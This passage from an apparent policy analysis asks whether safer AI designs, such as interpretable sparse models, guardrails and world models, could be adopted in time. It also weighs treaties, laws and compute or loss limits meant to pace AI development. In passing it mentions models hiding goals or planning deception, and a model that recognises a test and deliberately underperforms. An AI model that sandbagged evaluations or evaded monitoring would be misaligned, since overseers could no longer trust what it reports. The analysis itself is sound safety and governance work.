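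In the earlier examples, a design that took 4 years was late for a milestone 3 years away but early for one 13 years away. A replacement with a standing lag is late for every milestone, because ordinary models always reach the dangerous capability first. More time helps only if researchers use it to reduce the cost factor, if the sparse design gets a much larger budget than its rivals, or if the developers of ordinary models wait.

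With a sixfold yearly gain, the cost factor would have to fall to about 2.4 for the lag to shrink to six months. If the factor started at 100 and halved every year, that would take more than five years.

If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress for all designs, the yearly gain would be 36-fold and the delay from a 100-fold disadvantage would halve to 1.3 years, but the gap in capability would stay the same.

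### Cheaper designs that reveal less

*Steerling-8B* (2026), from the company Guide Labs, introduces a much larger language model that is partly readable. The model has 8 billion parameters and links its output to parts of the prompt, to concepts people can understand and to similar training data.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model for which software labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts. An added module splits the network's final internal state into three parts: the labelled concepts, about three times as many unlabelled concepts that the model learns during training, and a remainder. The last step before the output only adds up these parts, so people can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to a prediction.

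To measure the penalty from adding the module, the team trained pairs of smaller models, with and without it, over a thousandfold range of compute. The penalty was small and did not grow with scale. If the module raised the compute needed by a hypothetical 25%, the delay would be only about six weeks at a sixfold yearly gain.

Comparisons with other companies' models are harder to interpret because those models also differ in data and training, so the scores can't isolate the concept module's effect. Guide Labs reports an average benchmark score of 51.6 for Steerling-8B, about 10% below comparable models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Llama 2 and LLaDA were each trained with about twice as much compute as Steerling-8B, but Llama 2 scored 48.2 and LLaDA scored 61.8.

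The penalty is small because most of the network is unchanged. The module shows which concepts contributed to an answer, but the transformer that activated those concepts is still dense. About 88% of the prediction passes through the module, including its unlabelled concepts. The team let the rest bypass the module because forcing everything through made the model noticeably less capable. Guide Labs accepts in its summary of the report (2026) that Steerling-8B is "not a fully transparent model". Someone checking for a hidden goal might find it in a labelled concept, but it could also be in the parts without labels.

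A design between these two extremes limits how many neurons are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer to respond to each token. They asked a language model to describe what a neuron responds to, then predict from the description which new texts would activate it. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same training loss and 50% for guessing.

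The sparse model's feed-forward layers were eight times as wide as the dense model's. An eightfold rise in compute would mean a delay of about 14 months, but eightfold is probably an overestimate because other parts of the network stayed the same size. Nobody has yet shown that this ratio holds for large models.

### What the authors want to use it for

In a forum post with the same title as the paper (2025), Leo Gao writes that the main aim of OpenAI's researchers is to build a fully readable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. They do not propose to replace frontier models with weight-sparse ones. In a note on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train new models a "downside" that the team accepts because it makes the circuits so clean.

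A constant lag does little harm to this aim, because GPT-3 dates from 2020. By the formula, even a 1,000-fold increase in cost would have fit within GPT-3's original budget by 2024, if the efficiency gains had carried over. Keeping a larger model readable is harder, and the paper's 2026 conference version still calls this a challenge.

The team also wants to use sparse models to study dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to predict the other type. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect.

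A bridged model could focus on a narrow subject such as deception or goal-seeking, and contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This would need much less compute than explaining everything the dense model does. Companies could also keep their existing models, as they could with a guardrail. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise lists two ways to reduce the compute needed for readable models: extracting sparse circuits from dense models, and finding more efficient ways to train readable ones.

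People may be able to read parts of a dense model even without pairing it with a sparse one. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that some neurons in ordinary language models are as useful for tracing circuits as the concepts extracted by a second network. To the extent that this works, people can get some of the benefit of sparse models without delay.

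### Whether small models tell us about large ones

There is some evidence that studying small, readable models can help us understand larger ones. Gao and colleagues found that widening a sparse model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it more capable and easier to read. The same tokens also tend to be hard for sparse and dense models to predict, and the bracket mistake occurred in both. Large models might therefore use the same mechanisms that people first identified in small ones.

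But the circuits become harder to follow even within these simple tasks. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, compared with 41 for the quotation circuit. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without already knowing the task. They could only partly explain how a model stores whether a variable holds text or a set.

In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of Gao's post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. The paper says that complex behaviour in capable models would produce enormous circuits, which people might need AI to interpret. It also says that such models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

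Small models may also lack the mechanisms that matter most for safety. A model as capable as GPT-3 may be too weak to plan a deception over many steps, in which case it would have no circuit for doing so. Researchers could then understand every circuit in it and still not know what to look for in a model that can plan this way.

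## The transformer and its rivals, and how long a new architecture takes to be adopted

A readable network would not make AI safer until companies used it, even if it cost no more than an ordinary one. Companies have changed the architecture of their language models several times in the past decade, mainly to make them faster, cheaper or more capable. The dates of those changes give a rough idea of how long adoption takes.

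### From attention to ChatGPT

In 2014, the usual neural translation program read a whole sentence, compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and wrote the translation from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed length limited how well these programs translated. They let the network search the original sentence for the relevant parts each time it chose a word. With this early form of attention, the network translated English into French about as well as the best conventional system.

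Their network still worked through a sentence one word after another. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which dropped this word-by-word processing and relied on attention alone. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. OpenAI scaled the design up to GPT-3 in 2020, and ChatGPT brought it to the general public in November 2022. The transformer took three years to get from its first paper to a very large model and almost five and a half to reach mass use.

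*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), a history of the leading AI companies, describes how Google had a working conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but held it back because of worries about safety and its reputation. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and announced a rival, Bard, in about two months. Bard made a factual error in its own advertisement, and Google lost $100 billion of market value in a day. A company that already has a working design can evidently release it very quickly once a competitor has shown that people want it, though it may not do so very carefully.

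### Three later designs

A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so it can have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. The idea dates from 1991. Google researchers used it in a very large language model in January 2017, and seven years later the company used it in Gemini 1.5 Pro to reduce running costs. It is now common. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes Nemotron 3.5 Super, which has 120 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for each token.

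Another group of designs replaces most of the attention. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023, instead keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with every token. This type of layer is called a state-space layer. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba uses a related layer, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) gives its update rule, which can be written as

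S_new = αS + βk(v − αSᵀk)ᵀ

S is the memory, a table of numbers. The layer stores the new information, v, under the label k. The number α, between 0 and 1, makes older memories fade. The bracket is the difference between v and what the memory already holds under k, and β sets how much of that difference the layer writes.

Because the memory never grows, it cannot reproduce every earlier word exactly. Developers therefore build hybrids that keep ordinary attention in some layers, one in four in Qwen's case. Qwen's team tested this by training 25-billion-parameter models that differed in their attention layers. The hybrid beat the full-attention version on eight of nine benchmarks and averaged 53.8 against 49.9. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter hybrid of Mamba and attention that Nvidia released in June 2026, two and a half years after the Mamba paper.

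Text diffusion departs further from the ordinary language model, which writes one token at a time. A typical text diffusion model starts with blanks and fills in many of them at once, over several passes. Researchers were applying the method to text by 2021, and the company Inception launched a commercial version, Mercury 1, in 2025. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* introduces Mercury 3, which came out in October 2026. Mercury 3 is more than 40 times as large as the first version and writes over 1,000 tokens a second.

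*Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model beat three rivals on a range of tests while running four to eight times as fast. But the rivals were small, fast models such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, not their makers' flagships. Use is also still modest. According to Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, thousands of developers had built with the previous generation and dozens of businesses had put it into production.

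One reason text diffusion has not spread further is the amount of compute needed for training. A widely quoted study found that a diffusion model needs 16 times as much training compute as an ordinary one to predict text equally well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to check this in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. Their first estimate, using much the same method as the earlier study, was 17.8 times. It fell to 12.8 when they scored the same models in the order the models actually fill in the blanks, so almost a third of the gap came from how it was measured.

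Changes to the design then reduced the gap further. A model that fills in blocks of 32 tokens, and uses separate parts to read the finished text and to fill in the blanks, needed 7.8 times as much compute as an ordinary model. With blocks of 4 tokens, it needed only 3 times as much. But smaller blocks leave less to do in parallel, so the version that needs the least compute to train loses some of the speed that makes diffusion attractive. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the rate used earlier for sparse networks, factors of 3 and 7.8 correspond to delays of about 7 and 14 months.

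| Design | Key paper | Later model | Years between | Position of the later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | GPT-3, 2020 | 3 | Leading language model of its time |
| Transformer | 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5½ | Mass use |
| Mixture of experts | 2017 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 | 7 | Leading commercial model |
| Mamba hybrid | 2023 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 2026 | 2½ | Large open model |
| Text diffusion | 2021 | Mercury 3, 2026 | 5 | Competitor to small, fast models |

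### Changes that fit existing chips and code

The three later designs all run on the chips that companies already own, and text diffusion uses them more fully. Wang and colleagues calculate that an Nvidia H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. A model that writes one token at a time for a few users does little computation with each weight it fetches, so much of the chip sits idle. If a diffusion model serves 8 users and fills in 32 tokens at once for each, the chip does about 256 operations per byte, close to the 300 it can manage.

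A new design can also be built from models that companies have already trained. Google's DiffusionGemma started as an ordinary Gemma 4 model, and O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, announced it in June as up to four times faster. Thakoor (2026), in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, writes that the conversion took less than a tenth of the tokens used to train the original. The converted model fills in blocks of 256 tokens and can still write one token at a time with only slightly worse results. This is encouraging for LawZero's plan to adapt existing models, although it is easier to test whether a model can write text in a new way than whether it is honest.

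Customers can switch easily too. Mercury 3 accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's models, so a business can try it without rewriting its software.

Weight-sparse networks would be among the hardest designs to adopt, because today's fastest chips waste most of their computation on the zeros. Guide Labs' concept module and LawZero's predictor would be easier, since both keep the transformer and run on ordinary chips. Dalrymple's gatekeeper also needs no new chip, but it depends on customers being willing to write down what counts as harm, and the history of these architectures gives no indication of how long that would take.

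### What four successes can prove

These cases show that the large-model stage can take as little as two and a half years. The table leaves out the many architectures that nobody adopted, so it can't be used to estimate what share of new designs succeed.

Looking only at designs that have already been adopted also makes adoption seem faster than it is. Suppose that researchers published 20 designs in 2017, and that companies adopted one after 1 year, another after 2 years, and so on up to 20 years. By the end of 2026, companies would have adopted nine of them, with a median delay of 5 years. The other 11 would still be unadopted, and the median delay for all 20 would eventually be 10.5 years.

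The measured adoption time also depends on the starting date. Mixture of experts took 33 years from the original idea, but 7 from its first very large language model. Estimating how long a safer design will take therefore first requires deciding whether today's version resembles the attention paper of 2014 or the transformer of 2017. Weight-sparse transformers look more like the attention paper, because people can read their circuits only in tiny models.

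Each of the four designs spread because it offered speed, lower cost or better results to the company that adopted it, not because it was safer. A safer design usually gives up some of these advantages. The four adoption times are therefore best used as estimates for a safer design that also has a commercial advantage. Assume such a design existed now and had a median adoption time of 2.5 years, with the spreads used throughout these examples. It would have about a 40% chance of being in use in time if the median time available were 2 years, and an 8% chance if the median were 9 months.

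AI might shorten the time it takes to adopt a new architecture, because much of the work is writing and testing code. Constantin reports that Inception used swarms of Mercury 3 agents to improve Mercury 3 itself.

### Why companies keep to their recipe

Even a compatible change takes a lot of work, as Qwen's team found. The team wrote new low-level code for its memory layers, which made them run two to three times as fast in one direction of training and about twice as fast in the other. The new architecture and training algorithm also changed the best learning rate and batch size, so the team had to refit the formulas it used to choose them. It then trained models at four times the best learning rate to check that they stayed stable.

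Removing word-order signals from a model's attention layers made little difference during pretraining, but after post-training the altered model was much more likely to keep writing forever. A company that judged a new design by its pretraining results could therefore spend a large sum before discovering a fault, whereas it has already found most such faults in its current recipe.

The Qwen team's engineering produced a model that matched or came close to a predecessor with three times as many parameters, using about a ninth of the training compute, though the architecture was only one of several improvements. A safer design would need the same engineering and might not reduce training compute.

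Fletcher and Khan add that Nvidia's dominance limits the architectures a company can realistically explore, because everyone depends on what its chips and software do efficiently. They also mapped the careers of about 60 leading figures across some 40 organisations and found a small, dense network centred on OpenAI. They suggest that people who move between the same few companies carry the same habits, and so prefer small improvements to changes that might do worse at first. The map of careers can't confirm this hypothesis. Companies might also choose similar designs because those designs work best.

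Bengio told Wiblin in April that competition keeps the leading companies so focused on short-term survival that they put all their attention into "small incremental changes to the current recipe". He said they could afford to try another recipe, but that it would also take people and code. He thinks the main obstacle is a lack of attention rather than bad intentions.

Wiblin said that if Anthropic or OpenAI moved 20% of its staff to a new design and it failed, the company would fall behind its main competitor. A company that was already behind would risk less, he said, and might overtake the leaders if the design worked. Bengio found this plausible, but neither could name a likely candidate. If they are right, the first large user of a safer design may be a company or government that is behind, and the leaders would still have to adopt it afterwards.

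### When alternatives succeeded

From the companies' histories, Fletcher and Khan conclude that alternatives succeeded when they matched a commercial opportunity, and stalled when they needed long-term protection inside an institution, gave slow feedback or depended on public coordination. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for instance, had a four-year mandate to study how to control highly capable AI, but the company dissolved it within a year. Most of their examples are projects and policies like this one, so they are better evidence about organisations than about architectures.

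Their last category is alternatives that failed or were absorbed because others could copy the distinctive part. This is bad for a start-up but may be the best outcome for safety. If OpenAI and Google copied LawZero's training method, LawZero might lose its funding and still achieve its aim. A group that wants its design to spread this way should publish the method and the code, and make it easy to add to an existing model. Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, is a partial precedent. Anthropic published it in 2022, but Fletcher and Khan think the company missed a brief chance to make the method an industry-wide standard.

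Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI both need years of protected funding, and nobody will know how well their safety arguments hold until late in the work. Fletcher and Khan associate these features with stalling. The guardrail version of Scientist AI looks better by their criteria because companies could buy it as a product.

### Whether language models are enough

All this assumes that the transformer, with modifications, will lead to the capabilities that people worry about. According to Sarma and colleagues, this assumption is the central point of disagreement in forecasting. Those who think present designs are enough point out that performance has improved predictably with compute over several orders of magnitude, and see no reason for this to stop at any particular scale. Those who disagree say language models lack an understanding of cause and effect, or fail when a problem differs too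 much from their training data. They also note that the supply of good public text may run out between 2026 and 2032, and that AI-written text may not fully replace it.

If the critics are right, there is more time than METR's trend suggests. But the design that eventually matters would be one nobody has built yet, and some of today's safety work would not apply to it.

### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has worked out this view in unusual detail. He argues that a system that only predicts the next token can't reach human-level intelligence, because it has no model of the world, no sensory contact with it, and no real ability to plan. In January 2026 he left Meta after 12 years and founded AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs.

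The design Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 learns mainly by observation. It turns what it observes into an abstract description and predicts how that description will change. When it watches traffic, for example, it should predict that a car will turn, but it need not predict how each leaf on a tree will move. This saves computation on details that are impossible to predict and usually don't matter.

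To act, the system imagines different series of actions and picks the one with the lowest total cost:

total cost = Σ ( task cost of s_t + guardrail cost of s_t ), where s_{t+1} = W(s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the predicted state of the world at step t, a_t is the action, and W is the world model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has to fetch coffee and each second adds 1 penalty point. The direct route takes 20 seconds but would knock someone over, for which the guardrail adds 1,000 points. The detour takes 35 seconds and harms nobody. The total penalties are 1,020 and 35, so the robot takes the detour.

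LeCun considers such systems controllable because people write these objectives and the system applies them to every plan before it acts. A language model has no equivalent place to put a rule, so developers can only train it to behave well and then test whether it does.

However, the robot will avoid only the harms its designers listed, and only if its world model predicts them correctly. Safeguarded AI has the same two weaknesses, but it requires a proof that the plan meets the specification. LeCun's design also includes a component that estimates longer-term costs. Because this component is trained rather than written directly, it could learn to favour outcomes its designers did not intend. The design's controllability is therefore an advantage over training alone, but it is much weaker than a guarantee.

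In October 2024 LeCun said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. AMI Labs is less than a year old. Even if it had a design today as promising as the transformer was in 2017, and scaled it up as quickly, it would not have its equivalent of GPT-3 until the end of 2029. Fletcher and Khan consider AMI Labs perhaps the most significant attempt so far to bring a different line of research to the frontier, but doubt whether it has the resources to compete.

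### Byrnes's warning about a sudden advance

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, also expects language models to fall short, but in his 2025 essays *Foom & Doom* he draws a much more worrying conclusion than LeCun does. He thinks the human brain relies on a fairly simple learning method that nobody has worked out. Someone who found it could build a system that learned as people do, from much less data and with much less compute than a language model needs.

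Such a system might look unimpressive until shortly before it surpassed people. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. A team of 100 people could do 30 person-years of work in under four months, if they could divide it perfectly. By then it would be too late to begin on a safer version, because even the fastest design in the table took two and a half years to spread. The new design could also run in the large data centres that companies have already built for language models.

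He also expects this kind of AI to be harder to make safe. Language models get much of their behaviour from imitating people, and many reason in words that people can read. A brain-like system would learn what to do mainly from a reward, and would pursue whatever goals that reward gave it. In 2023 Byrnes made a similar criticism of LeCun's proposal, pointing out that nobody knows how to write the built-in costs so that the system would reliably care about people.

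The history of architectures gives some evidence against such a sudden jump. Attention, the transformer, Mamba and text diffusion all improved in public over several years, through versions that were useful but limited. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman within days, but only at a game with fixed rules. Byrnes can reply that the other designs needed more compute at every step, and that his would not. Four cases, all from the same family of methods, can't rule this out. Mixture of experts even shows that a powerful idea can be available long before people know how to use it, since suitable hardware arrived only decades after the idea.

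### Language models in 2026

This year, language models have proved very difficult theorems, finished software tasks that take people about a working week, and sped up AI research at Anthropic. These results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that language models can't plan.

LeCun may be right about next-token prediction alone, but companies have already added reinforcement learning and tools to it without replacing the transformer.

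The case for a new architecture is stronger for abilities that are hard to check. The best models are still little better than chance at choosing between research proposals, and METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations in their test useful. We also can't infer much about robots from progress with text and code. Sarma and colleagues say the best evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Scaling is probably enough if those models can handle problems unlike anything in their training, but the critics' case becomes stronger if they can't.

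Most of an AI researcher's work is text, code and mathematics, so a lack of physical understanding may hardly delay AI that can do all of it. LeCun's argument implies a longer delay before AI can do every human job. Byrnes's scenario is also compatible with fast progress in language models, because they might discover the new design themselves. This year's results in mathematics weaken some critics' objection that present systems can't make that kind of conceptual leap.

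A planner who isn't sure whether AI needs a new architecture should check whether a safer design would still work with one. Suppose there is a 75% chance that language models are enough, with a median of 2 years available, and a 25% chance that AI needs a new architecture, with a median of 10 years available. A safer design that takes a median of 4 years to develop then has a 37% chance of being ready in time if it works with either kind of AI. If it works only with transformers, the chance is 16%, because it can't be used in the case where there is more time.

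Work on reading a transformer's circuits is the most exposed to this risk. A proof checker can check a proof from any source. A guardrail that evaluates proposed actions could in principle also protect against a new type of agent, if someone can describe those actions accurately and the agent has not become too capable for the guardrail.

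## Proposals to slow capability growth

A safer AI design that would arrive too late on current forecasts could still be ready in time if AI progress slowed. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026).

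A pause stops progress for a time, whereas pacing means choosing how fast it goes. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks a pause would be a blunder because development would later resume from a worse position. He finds pacing more sensible but says nobody knows what it would mean in practice.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, each with a veto. People could keep using existing models, but the treaty would limit how many arithmetic operations new training could use.

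| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

The upper limit is about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. A compute limit alone would not hold capabilities down for long. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a training run at the limit would match today's 10²⁶-operation models after 2.6 years. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use, it would take 4.2 years.

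The treaty would therefore also ban research that greatly improves general-purpose AI or greatly reduces the compute it needs. The draft articles in the longer 2025 version extend this ban to kinds of AI other than today's neural networks. Without that clause, someone who found the efficient, brain-like learning method that Byrnes worries about could stay below every compute limit.

### Finding the chips and the researchers

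Compliance checks would start with the chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the few factories that make them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored building.

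The size of that exemption follows from the limits on training. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A hidden cluster of this size could therefore run some unapproved experiments, but not train a large model quickly.

In the monitored buildings, inspectors could measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require slow connections between chips. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so this limit would prevent training but still allow finished models to run.

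Research is harder to check than chips because it may leave little physical trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. An unfamiliar method in the code of an approved training run would also suggest that someone had done banned research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms but leaves open which research to restrict. That choice matters for safer designs because a new training method may make a model both easier to trust and more capable.

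### How long a slowdown might last

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last as long as necessary, "potentially decades". Their suggested conditions for lifting it include a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and controls against misuse. Alignment research would take up much of the time, and governments would use the rest to prepare for unemployment and the concentration of power.

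*A Narrow Path*, a plan that Andrea Miotti and colleagues published in 2024, is more specific. It forecast superintelligence within 3 to 15 years (between 2027 and 2039) and proposed measures to prevent it for 20 years. That delay is longer than even the slowest forecast, which makes sense if nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. But the measures would have to be in force before 2027, which is now a year away or less.

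Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 plans start from how much time people in power would be willing to devote to safety. In Plan A, a strong international agreement allows a slowdown of about 10 years. Plan B assumes that the US government protects the lead of American companies, which gives them one to three years for safety. In Plan C, the leading company can use only its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D applies when the company is unwilling to use even that lead, and at most a few dozen concerned employees work on safety with about 3% of its compute.

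Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants something close to the shorter end of Plan B. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

How much two years would achieve depends on how quickly safety research pays off. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which one year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. Two years cut it to 13% and three to 5%, so most of the benefit comes early. Gan chose these numbers to fit a scenario by the AI Futures Project rather than estimating them from data. If the problem needs an idea nobody has had yet, the first few years of research could achieve almost nothing.

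Some researchers hope a short pause would be enough because AI could do the safety research. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble. An AI capable of solving the safety problem might already be too dangerous to trust with it, while a weaker one might not solve it in time.

### Limits on compute, loss or capability

A slowdown also requires a quantity to limit. Regulators can measure training compute before a run begins, but it has become a poor guide to the model's capabilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, which Hastings-Woodhouse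 (2025) reviews in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal from his counterpart at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki suggested that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each limit only when they have become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

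where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. It also shows the recent acceleration clearly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

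But pretraining loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining, including through reinforcement learning. The table gives figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. The scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
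| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. It would also have given companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially more dangerous. Such a rule could be worse than none for Scientist AI, whose predictor must not be trained with reinforcement learning, because it would restrict the predictor's only way to become more capable while rivals could still use reinforcement learning.

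Companies could also manipulate the measured loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. If it gives Z a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing that letter is infinite. An auditor would notice this trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. The three still support a limit on loss as a start, because later versions of the limit could close the gaps.

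Kaplan proposes combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These track the actual dangers more closely, but they mostly become available only once a model exists, and a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly on it. Regulators would therefore still need some limit that applies before training.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests limiting the share of a company's chips that work on making AI more capable. In its example, the share falls from 66% to 20%, and more than half the chips serve customers. If algorithmic progress depends on the square root of experiment compute, as in Cotra's model, and the supply of labour stays the same, this cut would slow progress to √(20/66), or about 55%, of its former rate. The limit would have to tighten over time, because if the company's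 total compute doubled every six months, the 20% share would provide as much compute as the original 66% share after about 10 months.

Companies would log what every chip does, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen think simple logging would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. Anthropic has begun to publish some of the relevant figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

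### The SAFE AI Act and its 18-month wait

Voluntary limits leave the decision with the companies. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company should not be trusted to regulate itself, because it is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei also wants legislation, and his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), lists five principles for it, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

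*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft American law, the SAFE AI Act, that would let a body in the Commerce Department limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or limit the compute and other inputs it uses. The same body could require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Two rival bills would also let the government block dangerous models, but neither directly addresses the pace of development.

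Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after enactment, which would be June 2028 even if the draft became law today. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, and OpenAI's target for a true automated AI researcher is March 2028.

Using the spreads from the earlier examples, if the median forecast for the milestone is 9 months away, there is only a 16% chance that it will still be ahead after 18 months. If the median is 2 years away, the chance is 66%. If Congress took another six months to pass the bill, these chances would fall to 8% and 50%. The emergency powers therefore matter much more than the rest of the bill if the shortest forecasts are right.

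An official would need good information about what is happening inside the companies to use those powers well. The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, which may help until the law's own evaluators are in place.

### Rivals and secret projects

A country that slows down alone may lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain a couple of years before someone else did. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

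Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply that slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones, which learn from American models and could steal American algorithms. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's advances, so it needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. However, some domestic rules that lower the leader's own risk raise the risk for the world, because they slow the leader late in development, when a less careful follower can match a very capable system.

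Gan then asks how long an agreement between the two could last when each might secretly cheat. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret project would need less and less time to reach the point where the others stopped. For the follower, that time falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years. Once it drops below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating exceeds the benefit of cooperation.

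Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to 31.8 months, and doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. If the agreement also commits both countries to matched, verified safety research, cooperation would last 25.5 months. Work on safer designs could therefore help a pause last, as well as use the time it provides.

These numbers depend heavily on invented inputs, but they suggest that an agreement based only on monitoring would be hard to sustain for decades. The same applies to *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race and pause from 2035 to 2040. The treaty by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this problem, because its council could limit the production of new chips. If the stock of chips stopped growing, the time needed to catch up would shrink much more slowly.

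### Progress stored up during a pause

If chips and ideas accumulate while developers are not allowed to use them, capability can jump suddenly later, which researchers call an overhang. Suppose a two-year pause stops large training runs but allows theoretical research. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and compute doubles every six months, developers end the pause with 36 times the efficiency and 16 times the chips, equivalent to 576 times as much compute as before. They would then pass quickly through levels of capability at which safety researchers had hoped to study the models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes Anthropic's related worry that companies would spend the extra time finding better ways to train.

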